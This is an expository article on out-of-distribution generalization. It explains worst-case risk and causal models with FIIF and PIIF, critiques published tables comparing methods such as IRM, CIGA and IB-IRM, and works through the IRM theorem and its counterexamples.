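# Comparing Out-of-Distribution Algorithms by Guarantee, Environment Knowledge and Causal Assumptions

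## Environments, causal models and what a guarantee means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. But data differ between hospitals, camera sites and laboratories, so a model that scores well on new examples from the places that supplied its training data can do badly in a new place. Researchers have proposed many algorithms for this problem, and often compare them in tables that record whether an algorithm has a guarantee, whether it must be given the source of each training example, and which causal model of the data it supports. The best-known table, in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues,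 2022), covers ten methods. Its columns depend on a few definitions from statistics and causal modelling.

### Cows, camels and backgrounds

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) describes a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

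Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. Each country is an environment, or "domain" in many papers, which means a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. An environment label records which country a photograph came from. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same everywhere. The background is a spurious feature, because its relation to the label differs between the two countries and could vanish or reverse in beach photographs.

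Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the photographs and minimizes the average loss. It ignores the environment labels, so the shift from 80% to 90% affects it only through the pooled average. Arjovsky notes that with unlimited data ERM would solve this particular problem, since shape predicts the label perfectly and background does not. But when data is finite and the network has more parameters than examples, many solutions fit the training set without error, and training tends to settle on a simple one, such as relying on the texture of grass.

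Larger models still learn spurious correlations. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) lists pairings of object and background, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, as a dominant source of these correlations in models that match images with text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes background shortcuts that can persist even when the object is absent from the picture.

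### Worst-case risk, and why it needs assumptions

Let f be a predictor and ℓ a loss function. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there, R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)]. Write E_all for the set of all environments that the assumptions allow, seen and unseen. The usual goal of OOD generalization is then to find the predictor that solves

min over f of ( max over e in E_all of R^e(f) ).

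The inner maximum is the worst-case risk of f. Arjovsky defends minimizing it as the simplest goal that captures the problem, but grants that it has drawbacks. A single very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, and two predictors that tie in that environment can still differ greatly in easier ones. One could minimize the average over environments instead, but that requires a probability distribution over environments, which people can rarely write down. If test environments came from the same pool as the training environments, and nothing else were known, ERM would be the best available method.

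The goal cannot be achieved without restrictions on E_all, as *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows. For any classifier f with outputs 0 and 1, an unrestricted E_all contains an unseen environment in which the correct label of every example is 1 − f(x). The classifier is wrong on every example there, so its worst-case risk under 0–1 loss is 1, the largest possible value. Better training cannot help, because any classifier it produces has such an environment.

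*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting the learner to a few candidate functions is not enough to guarantee generalization either. In its setting, a learner sees every label in a finite region of an infinite input space and must recover the labelling function everywhere else. If the class contains more than two functions, no amount of training data fixed in advance suffices for every choice of region. This is because, among any three yes/no functions on an infinite set, two must agree on infinitely many inputs, and all the training inputs may come from those. A guarantee therefore always applies to a class of functions together with a particular way of dividing inputs into training and test sets.

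Restricting E_all can make this possible again. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), for instance, assumes that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in every environment, and derives a sufficient number of training environments for linear predictors. Arjovsky's general requirement is that some invariance holds across E_all and that the training environments vary enough to expose it.

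### Structural causal models and interventions

Most of the methods in the comparison tables take their restrictions from causality. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of assignments, one per variable, each of the form

X_i ← f_i(Pa(X_i), N_i).

Here Pa(X_i), the "parents" of X_i, are its direct causes, and N_i is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments. The assignments work like a computer program that draws the noise, then computes each variable after its causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which cannot contain directed loops.

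An intervention replaces one or more of these assignments, or changes their noise, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, moving a herd of cows to a beach replaces the assignment for the background but not the one for a cow's shape. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment. An SCM therefore defines E_all as the set of distributions that the permitted interventions can produce.

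Arjovsky works through a small case, with independent standard normal noise in all three lines:

- X1 ← N1
- Y ← X1 + N_Y
- X2 ← β(e)·Y + N2

X1 is a cause of Y, X2 is an effect of Y, and environments differ only in β(e). Suppose training covers β = 10 and β = 20. At β = 10, the best linear predictor that uses both variables is (X1 + 10·X2)/101, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. The predictor f(X) = X1 has an error of 1, about a hundred times as large. At β = −200, the first predictor's error rises to about 865, while the error of f(X) = X1 is still 1. If β can take any value, every linear predictor with nonzero weight on X2 has unbounded worst-case risk. Training already provided evidence that X2 is an unstable predictor, because the regression of Y on X2 has different coefficients at β = 10 and β = 20.

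In Arjovsky's definition, a valid intervention keeps the graph free of loops, keeps the expected value of Y given its parents unchanged, and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range. If E_all contains every valid intervention, the predictor that uses only the direct causes of Y is optimal in the worst case. The condition on Y's expected value can fail when the assignment for Y itself changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026) study such changes in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. They split the probability of a label given the features into a fixed part and a changing part. They learn the fixed part in training, but need unlabelled inputs from the test environment to estimate the changing part.

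### Fully and partially informative invariant features

A causal graph between pixels would make little sense, so models of images or molecules treat hidden factors as the causes. Let C be an invariant factor such as an animal's shape, S a spurious factor such as the background, and E the environment. C and S together generate the input X. Two SCMs recur in this literature, and they differ in one equation.

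| | FIIF | PIIF |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Y ← f_inv(C, N_Y) | Y ← f_inv(C, N_Y) |
| Spurious factor | S ← f_spu(C, E, N_S) | S ← f_spu(Y, E, N_S) |
| Input | X ← f_gen(C, S) | X ← f_gen(C, S) |

The noise terms are independent of each other and of C and E. Under fully informative invariant features (FIIF), the rest of the input gives no further information about Y once C is known. Under partially informative invariant features (PIIF), S depends on Y, so S contains information about the label noise N_Y that C does not. Ahuja and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, define it by whether Y is independent of X given the invariant features. This independence holds in every environment under FIIF and fails in at least one under PIIF.

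Ahuja and colleagues place most human-labelled datasets under FIIF because annotators labelling a photo of an animal, for example, look at the animal and ignore the field it stands in. If the animal is blurred, an annotator may fall back on the background, which moves the data towards PIIF. Both patterns can occur in the same dataset, and *DivIL* (2025) calls this case mixed informative invariant features.

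A binary example shows the difference. C is a fair coin, and Y is a copy of C that noise flips with probability 0.25. Under PIIF, S is a copy of Y that the environment flips with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test time. These are the rates for one training environment and the test environment in Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits that Arjovsky uses. Under FIIF, S is a copy of C, flipped with the same probabilities. The table shows the probability that Y = 1 when C = 1.

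| Model | If S = 1 | If S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| FIIF, training or test | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| PIIF, training | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| PIIF, test | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| PIIF without label noise | 1 | 1 |

Under PIIF, the best predictor in training repeats S. It is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test. A predictor that repeats C is right 75% of the time in both. If the environment may flip S at any rate, no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time in the worst case, because S carries no information about the label when the rate is one half.

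The last row shows why PIIF needs label noise. If C determines Y exactly, a noisy copy of Y is also a noisy copy of C, so S adds no information about Y beyond what C provides, and the PIIF equations become FIIF equations. Chen and colleagues omit the noise terms from both models for simplicity, but if the equations are taken literally, the two models would no longer differ in whether C is fully informative.

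Under FIIF, a trained model can use S even though S adds no information, partly because the data are finite, as Arjovsky points out. The rest of the explanation depends on where the test data lie.

### Support overlap

The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. Joint support overlap means that every combination of invariant and spurious factor values in the test data also occurs in at least one training environment. Only the frequencies of these combinations can change, so the test data may be concentrated where training data were rare. A weaker condition requires overlap of the invariant factor alone. Each test point's invariant value must then occur in at least one training environment, but its spurious value is unrestricted.

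In Arjovsky's example, some training cows are not on grass, so a test set full of cows on beaches can still satisfy joint overlap. If every training cow had been on grass and every camel on sand, a cow on sand would fall outside the training support, even though cows and sand had each appeared in training.

An example adapted from Ahuja and colleagues shows why overlap in S matters. Let C and S take the values 0 and 1, let Y = C without noise, and let all four combinations occur in training. The rule "predict 1 if C + 0.5·S is at least 0.75" classifies all four correctly. Although it uses the spurious factor S, it stays correct as long as S is 0 or 1. In an environment where S can be 5, an example with C = 0 scores 2.5 and the rule is wrong. Without overlap for S, only a rule that ignores S is safe.

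The assumption that the invariant factor overlaps across environments is harder to drop. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in linear classification, if the training values of C are bounded and a gap separates the two classes, every deterministic algorithm fails in some allowed environment. Any of several straight boundaries through the gap could have produced the data, and a new environment can contain examples that those boundaries classify differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because a line estimated in one region determines its values everywhere.

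Overlap also helps determine when ERM is enough. ERM finds the right answer if the expected label for a given input is the same in all environments, the supports coincide, and data and model capacity are unlimited. When the labels meet the first condition but the model still picks up the background, Arjovsky concludes that either the supports differ or there was too little data or model capacity.

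### The form of an OOD guarantee

An OOD guarantee is a theorem that if the data follow a given SCM and the training environments satisfy a given condition, then every exact solution of a given objective is optimal in the worst case. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) proves one such theorem. It assumes an SCM in which a hidden causal factor determines the label probabilities, and in which no input could come from two values of that factor with different label probabilities. It also requires joint support overlap. Under these conditions, any predictor with the lowest possible risk in every training environment has the lowest possible risk in every environment, and therefore the lowest worst-case risk.

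The assumption about the data is not derived from the theorem, and it usually rests on knowledge that the data don't contain. It makes the guarantee depend on its structural causal model (SCM), because different causal structures require incompatible kinds of invariance, as Behnam and Wang (2026) stress in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*.

The environment condition concerns the number and variety of training environments, or their support. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so labelling them as separate environments adds no variety. Vuong and colleagues point out that nobody can verify sufficient conditions such as theirs from a limited set of training environments. The condition compares those environments with unobserved ones.

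The objective is the exact mathematical problem in the theorem, including its constraints. Implementations often solve an easier problem, such as one that replaces a constraint with a penalty, and a proof about the original problem does not necessarily apply to the easier one.

If a predictor is optimal in the worst case, no alternative has a lower worst-case error, but that error can still be large. In the coin example, the optimal predictor is wrong a quarter of the time. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) also notes that theory bounds the risk of invariant models in general under a shift, but that the bound is not necessarily low.

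The guarantee must hold for "every exact solution" because a method can have more than one. In the noiseless example above, the rule that ignores S and the rule that gives it half weight both have zero training error, so both are exact solutions of ERM. If S can leave its training range, only the rule that ignores S is safe, so ERM has no guarantee there even though one of its solutions is perfect. "Exact" usually also means that the theorem assumes the true distribution of each training environment is known, as if the data were infinite. A network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample only approximately solves an estimated objective, so a theorem of this form does not cover it without a further argument about the size of the error.

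## The published comparison tables

Chen and colleagues' table compares algorithms that people could use for OOD generalization on graphs. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and the task is to assign each graph to a class. The last three methods in the table select a subgraph, such as a functional group in a molecule, and predict the class from it alone. The other seven come from work on images and other data in vector form.

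### Ten methods in four columns

| Method | What it does | OOD guarantee | Regime | Environments known | SCM support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM (invariant risk minimization) | Learns features for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment | Yes | R | Yes | PIIF |
| IB-IRM | Adds an information bottleneck to IRM | Yes | R | Yes | PIIF & FIIF |
| EIIL | Infers artificial environments, then trains for invariance across them | Yes | R | No | PIIF |
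| DANN | Learns features from which a second network cannot tell the environment | N/A | R | Yes | N/A |
| MatchDG | Gives similar features to matching examples from different environments | N/A | R | Yes | FIIF |
| GroupDRO | Minimizes the loss of the worst training group | N/A | R | Yes | N/A |
| CNC | Pulls together same-class examples that seem to differ in spurious features | N/A | R | No | N/A |
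| GIB | Selects a predictive subgraph that keeps little other information | Yes | G | No | FIIF |
| DIR | Selects a subgraph whose predictions stay stable when the rest of the graph changes | No | G | No | FIIF |
| CIGA | Selects the subgraph that graphs of one class have most in common | Yes | G | No | PIIF & FIIF |

The paper's discussion of related work shows what the columns mean. The first concerns worst-case risk. Chen and colleagues fault several methods because they "cannot guarantee a min-max optimal predictor without additional assumptions". The second, the regime, is the kind of data for which researchers developed the method, with R for real-valued vectors and G for graphs. The third records whether training needs environment labels. These labels are hard to obtain for graphs, because sorting molecules into meaningful environments takes expert knowledge. Chen and colleagues point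 out that random groups are a poor substitute, but they used random groups to run IRM and IB-IRM, so their experiments do not test either method under the conditions to which its "Yes" applies.

The last column means different things in different rows. Where the guarantee is "Yes", the column gives the SCM under which the guarantee holds. GIB's guarantee, for instance, holds under FIIF but not PIIF. But Chen and colleagues write in their appendix that DIR has no guarantee under either SCM, so its FIIF entry must instead describe the kind of data its inventors had in mind. MatchDG's FIIF entry makes sense only if read the same way, since its guarantee is listed as "N/A".

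DIR is marked "No" because Chen and colleagues rejected its inventors' theoretical justification, which depends on the quality of the component that picks the subgraph. That component can itself learn spurious correlations. Of the four methods marked "N/A", DANN and MatchDG seek features that look alike in every environment, while GroupDRO and CNC try to reduce the error of the worst group. According to the appendix, neither aim produces an OOD guarantee in this setting. Someone choosing a method can treat the two entries alike, since both mean that Chen and colleagues recognize no proof of optimal worst-case risk, although the "N/A" methods may have theorems of another kind.

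The table comes from the paper that proposes CIGA, and CIGA's row is the most favourable. CIGA is the only method listed that has a guarantee under both SCMs and doesn't need environment labels. IB-IRM comes closest but needs the labels. The table omits the conditions that CIGA's theorem requires. One is that every training environment supplies the same number of graphs, which nobody can check when the environments are unknown. Another is that the label determines the invariant factor at least as closely as the spurious one, H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y).

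The "Yes" entries for other methods also omit conditions. The appendix describes the results for IB-IRM and EIIL as limited to linear models, and the main text states that IRM and IB-IRM can fail on nonlinear problems when the training data do not cover the support of the test data.

### Task and support overlap as columns

Ahuja and colleagues published a more detailed table a year earlier. It covers only linear models and four methods: ERM, IRM, and their information-bottleneck versions, IB-ERM and IB-IRM. Its rows separate classification from regression, and overlap in the invariant features from overlap in the spurious ones.

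| Task | SCM | Invariant overlap | Spurious overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Either | No | Yes or no | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Classification | FIIF | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | PIIF | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | FIIF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | PIIF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
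| Regression | FIIF | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | PIIF | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Chen and colleagues give IRM a "Yes" with PIIF. If that means a guarantee under PIIF and none under FIIF, it agrees with only three of the six rows in which a guarantee is possible. The tables disagree in these cases:

- In PIIF classification without spurious overlap, Ahuja and colleagues deny IRM a guarantee.
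- In FIIF regression they grant it one, even though neither kind of feature needs to overlap.
- In FIIF classification with both kinds of overlap they also grant it one, but ERM has the same guarantee there, so the invariance constraint adds nothing.

The choice of task explains much of this. The theorem published with IRM concerns linear regression, while the graph problems of Chen and colleagues are classification problems. Their own appendix restates Ahuja and colleagues' theorem that IRM fails in FIIF classification when the spurious features do not overlap. A table without columns for task and overlap cannot show this result.

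The ten-row table omits ERM, although Ahuja and colleagues list it as having a guarantee in two rows of their own table, both for FIIF. If one favourable case is enough for a "Yes", as it seems to be for IRM, then ERM should have a row reading "Yes" for the guarantee, "No" for environments known and "FIIF" for SCM support. GIB has the same entries except under SCM support. Judged by these columns alone, ERM, which is ordinary training, would look as well founded as GIB, which was designed for robustness.

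The tables agree on IB-IRM wherever success is possible, but the first row limits the entry "PIIF & FIIF" because no method has a guarantee in classification unless the invariant features overlap. Here too the authors' own proposal does best, since IB-IRM is the only method with a "Yes" in all six remaining rows. The FIIF classification result without spurious overlap also depends on a condition that the table does not list. In the training environments, the spurious features must be a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, independent noise.

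### Assumptions as a column

*Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists each method's extra assumptions beside its guarantee. The paper's own method, LECI, selects a subgraph that is independent of the environment and leaves as little label information as possible in the rest of the graph. The comparison also includes GSAT, a graph method that uses an information bottleneck, and the two versions of CIGA.

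| Method | SCM | Guarantee | Extra information or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | FIIF | Necessity | Size of the true invariant subgraph |
| GSAT | FIIF | Sufficiency and necessity | Reversible predictor: the label determines the invariant subgraph |
| CIGA, version 1 | FIIF & PIIF | Sufficiency and necessity | Size of the true invariant subgraph |
| CIGA, version 2 | FIIF & PIIF | Sufficiency and necessity | H(C\|Y) ≤ H(S\|Y), and independence between parts of the spurious subgraph |
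| LECI | FIIF & PIIF | Sufficiency and necessity | Environment labels |

A method has "necessity" if the true invariant subgraph satisfies its condition, and "sufficiency" if only that subgraph does. An OOD guarantee needs sufficiency because it must hold for every exact solution, and a wrong subgraph can satisfy a condition that is only necessary. The "Necessity" that Gui and colleagues give DIR is therefore compatible with its "No" in the ten-row table.

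A second table in the same appendix shows whether each method can keep spurious parts out of the selected subgraph and include all the invariant parts. The first version of CIGA fails on both counts, despite its full guarantee in the table above. Gui and colleagues mark a method as failing if its preconditions are nearly impossible to satisfy, and they consider it impractical to determine the size of the true subgraph in advance. Whether CIGA "has a guarantee" therefore depends on whether a valid theorem is enough or people must also plausibly be able to meet its conditions.

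This table lists environment labels as one assumption among several. Gui and colleagues argue that without labels, the invariant and spurious subgraphs could be swapped without changing the observed data, so a method that doesn't use labels needs some other assumption. On this view, the "No" that counts in CIGA's favour in the ten-row table also means that CIGA has to assume something else. The two groups disagree about how often labels are available. Chen and colleagues say that they are usually unavailable for graphs, while Gui and colleagues say that they are commonly accessible and cite two benchmark collections that supply them. Each group's position suits its own method, but it is easy to check whether a particular dataset has labels.

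### Degrees of environment knowledge

The need for labels can also depend on the SCM. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, replace FIIF and PIIF with three alternative assumptions about the invariant factor C:

1. The input says nothing more about the label once C is known.
2. C is independent of the environment.
3. The environment says nothing more about the label once C is known.

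Their method needs no environment labels under the first assumption. It adds a penalty on differences in C between environments under the second assumption, and a penalty taken from IRM under the third. Both penalties require the labels, so a single entry under "environments known" would be wrong for at least one version of the method.

Environment labels can also be partly wrong. *Rank2Replace* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the environment labels used in training. With exact labels, IRM's accuracy on the worst group was 61.3%. It fell to 54.3% with 10% noise in the labels and to 50.1% with 20%. GroupDRO lost less, falling from 55.7% with exact labels to 50.9% with 20% noise. The order of the two methods at 20% noise is uncertain, because the gap is smaller than the reported variation. Still, IRM's drop of 11 points is large enough that its accuracy with exact labels is not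 a reliable guide to its accuracy with roughly correct ones.

*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) fits the old columns poorly in two respects. Its environments can be either given or inferred by clustering, so both "Yes" and "No" would be correct. ("Label-free" refers to class labels, which the method does not need while it learns its features.) Its guarantees concern what the learned features retain. One part of the method preserves both the core and the environment factors, and another shrinks the directions that distinguish environments without erasing them. Neither guarantee bounds worst-case risk, so a "Yes" beside IRM's would equate two different kinds of theorem.

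### What papers mean by FIIF and PIIF

Recent papers still use the two SCM labels to describe how widely a method applies. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) presents its assumptions as more general because they cover both FIIF and PIIF, and concludes that its method offers OOD generalization. In the ten-row table, it would get the same "PIIF & FIIF" entry as IB-IRM and CIGA. But these entries are not comparable, because the papers define the terms differently.

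Ahuja and colleagues define FIIF and PIIF by conditional independence, while Gui and colleagues define them by causal arrows. Gui and colleagues also include a third model, covariate shift, in which only the environment influences the spurious subgraph. Covariate shift satisfies Ahuja and colleagues' independence condition for FIIF, so the same data could be FIIF in their paper and covariate shift in Gui and colleagues' paper.

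Chen and colleagues use both kinds of definition. Under their independence condition, S and E together give no further information about Y once C is known. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) leaves out E and applies the condition to S alone, which can change how data are classified. In the PIIF coin example, suppose one environment flips S with probability 0.1 and another flips it with probability 0.9. If equal amounts of data from both are pooled, S matches Y exactly half the time. S then gives no information about Y and the data pass as FIIF, even though S can be used to predict Y with 90% accuracy when the environment is known.

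A larger difference is whether the environment may affect the invariant features. Ahuja and colleagues let the distribution of these features change between environments. Chen and colleagues define C as the part that the environment does not affect, and CIGA's underlying objective requires the selected subgraph to be independent of E. Suppose the environments are countries, and one has mostly cows while another has mostly camels. Animal shape then depends on the country, which Ahuja and colleagues allow but CIGA's definition of C does not. CIGA's theorem therefore does not cover a simple change in the mix of animals, even though CIGA and IB-IRM have the same entry, "PIIF & FIIF".

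*Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines PIIF and FIIF with yet another set of equations. In its PIIF model, the environment generates the invariant features. In its FIIF model, the invariant and spurious features depend on each other, a loop that the usual definition of an SCM forbids. The paper also gives image backgrounds as an example of PIIF, whereas Ahuja and colleagues place most human-labelled images under FIIF. A reader using the ten-row table to choose a method for photographs could therefore get opposite advice depending on which paper's definition of PIIF they use.

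## IRM: its theorem and its counterexamples

In the ten-row table, invariant risk minimization (IRM) has the entry "Yes, environments known, PIIF". The "Yes" is based on a theorem about linear regression in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method. IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction (ICP), which searches for subsets of the measured variables that predict the label the same way in every environment. ICP needs variables with a causal meaning, and its running time grows exponentially with their number. IRM learns its features instead, so people can apply it to inputs such as pixels.

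### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (The paper uses the word "classifier" for regression as well.) The objective is to

minimize over Φ and w: the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over the training environments e,

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

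Without the constraint, this would be ERM. In the example of cows photographed in two countries, if Φ keeps the background, the best classifier relies more on grass in the country where more of the cows stand on it, so no single w is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, one classifier can be optimal in both. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means the average label at a given feature value, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in all training environments where h occurs. It therefore doesn't restrict feature values that occur in only one environment.

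The objective is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimization problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues derived a practical version, IRMv1, by replacing the constraints with a penalty. They rejected the most obvious penalty, which is the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. As the weight of a spurious feature in Φ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so this distance jumps at exactly the point where the feature disappears. The gradient of the risk with respect to w has no such jump. They also fixed w at the number 1. Otherwise, training could shrink Φ and enlarge w to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing a single prediction. The result is to

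minimize over Φ: the sum over e of R^e(Φ) + λ·(d/dw R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. As λ grows, IRMv1 approaches a version, called "scalar IRM" below, in which the penalty must be zero.

Scalar IRM has a weaker constraint than IRM. With squared error, its penalty is zero when E[(Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X)] = 0, which is one equation per environment. This equation guarantees that multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error, whereas IRM's constraint concerns the average label at every feature value. For example, a Φ that outputs 0 for every input satisfies scalar IRM's constraint in any set of environments, even if the average label differs between them. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the error term to rule out such predictors, but left open whether the two terms together rule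 out all non-invariant ones. The penalty is also non-convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

### The linear regression theorem

The theorem assumes that every environment follows the equations

- Y = γ·Z1 + ε
- X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 holds the invariant features, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The other features, Z2, may be correlated with Z1 and ε in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. S is a fixed matrix that mixes the two groups into d observed inputs, and a linear map must be able to recover Z1 from these inputs. Let r be the rank of Φ, the number of independent directions it keeps. If more than d − r + d/r training environments lie in "linear general position", any classifier on Φ that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every possible environment.

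This number is largest at r = 1, where it equals 2d − 1. Ahuja and colleagues restate the theorem for "more than 2d" environments, which is therefore enough for every rank. They add that the solution's worst-case squared error equals the upper limit on the variance of ε, and that no predictor has a lower worst-case error.

Linear general position is a requirement of variety. For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions. The proof is by contradiction:

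1. Suppose that w is optimal on Φ in every training environment, but that the combined predictor differs from the invariant one by a nonzero vector x.
2. In each environment, the gradient of the squared error is then proportional to E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε].
3. Φ must map each of these gradients to zero, because otherwise a small change in w would reduce the error.
4. A representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero, but the gradients span more than that.

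With too few training environments, IRM's constraint can admit a predictor that fails in new ones, as a calculation on the regression example from Arjovsky's *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* shows. X1 is a cause of Y, X2 is an effect of Y, and the two training environments differ only in the strength β of the effect, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The invariant predictor X1 satisfies the constraint, but so does −0.796·X1 + 0.060·X2, because the best multiplier for this combination is exactly 1 in both environments. The combination's mean squared errors are 1.60 at β = 10 and 0.40 at β = 20, while the invariant predictor's error is 1 in both. The totals are equal, so IRM's objective does not favor either predictor. At β = −200, the invariant predictor's error is still 1, but the combination's is about 358. Training data from any third value of β would rule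 out the combination.

Three environments are therefore enough here, although the theorem requires at least four when d = 2 and r = 1. The theorem also requires the environments to vary in more ways than changes in β alone allow. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that sets of environments without linear general position have measure zero, so covariance matrices drawn at random would almost surely qualify. Real environments may differ in only one or two respects, as in this example, and then the result gives little assurance that they qualify.

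Arjovsky and colleagues call the required number of environments pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 input dimensions, IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM with only three training environments. They tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations, but could not formulate a version of general position that they could prove holds almost everywhere.

### More spurious dimensions than environments

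Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, criticize the theorem because it does not show that minimizing IRM's objective produces a representation of a suitable rank, and because it does not cover the case of too few environments. They analyze that case for a classification model. The label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, which is the same in every environment, and the d_e spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e, which changes with the environment. The input is an injective function of both groups of features, and the learner has unlimited data from E environments.

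When that function and the representation are linear, the invariant predictor is the best solution of IRM's objective if and only if E > d_e. The "if" direction needs mild conditions that exclude degenerate cases, and the "only if" direction assumes that the means μ_e are linearly independent. When E ≤ d_e, some combination of spurious features is equally useful in every training environment, and adding it to the invariant features lowers the training error without violating the constraint.

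Suppose two spurious features have variance 1 and, for positive examples, means (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for negative examples. Each feature's usefulness differs between the environments, but their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best classifier gives the sum the same weight in both. At test time the means might be (−2, −1), and the sum would point to the wrong class. A third training environment with means (1, 1) would show that the sum is not invariant, since the best weight on it is lower there.

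Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor if those features are informative enough. They expect real problems to have far more spurious dimensions than environments, in which case even an exact solution of IRM would be unsafe. However, the threshold E > d_e is specific to their model. In the regression example, a rival predictor remains even with two environments and only one spurious feature.

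### A nonlinear solution that behaves like ERM

For nonlinear functions, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost solves the penalized objective. For each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features and a matching ball for the opposite label. The balls are large enough to contain nearly all the training data. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor behaves like ERM.

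The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most p = exp(−d_e·min(t, t²)/8), where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions and t > 0 sets the size of the balls. The penalty shrinks in proportion to p², apart from a factor that depends on the dimension and the means. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and t = 0.5, p is about 3 in 100 trillion, so no realistic dataset would contain an example on which the construction and the invariant predictor differ. If a test environment is far enough from all the balls, nearly every test example falls outside them. If the correlation between the spurious features and the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the construction is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

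The theorem shows that this bad solution exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theorem also depends on the lack of overlap between environments. Because the environments barely overlap, the representation can in effect memorize them. This reply limits the result to test data unlike anything in training, but those are the data for which people would choose IRM over ERM. If the training environments covered the range of test environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ERM to do as well as IRM.

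*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, summarizes the theory as showing that IRM often fails in linear settings and can deteriorate sharply in nonlinear ones when test data depart from the training domains. The summary omits the number of environments, which determines whether IRM succeeds in the linear case.

### Two bits that separate IRM from IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does not require many dimensions or distant environments. In their example, neither the error term nor the penalty rules out a predictor that is not invariant, which answers the question Arjovsky and colleagues had left open. The example is a simplified Colored MNIST, similar to the PIIF coin example but with values of +1 and −1. X1 stands for the digit and differs from the label Y with probability α in every environment. X2 stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which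 depends on the environment. The loss is half the squared error, and the learner knows each training distribution exactly.

With α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, as in the original Colored MNIST, scalar IRM finds the same predictor as IRM. It outputs 0.5 times X1 and has a loss of 0.375 everywhere. ERM's loss rises to 0.985 at β = 0.9. But with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, the methods separate:

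| | ERM | IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction if X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Training loss at β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training loss at β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test loss at β = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

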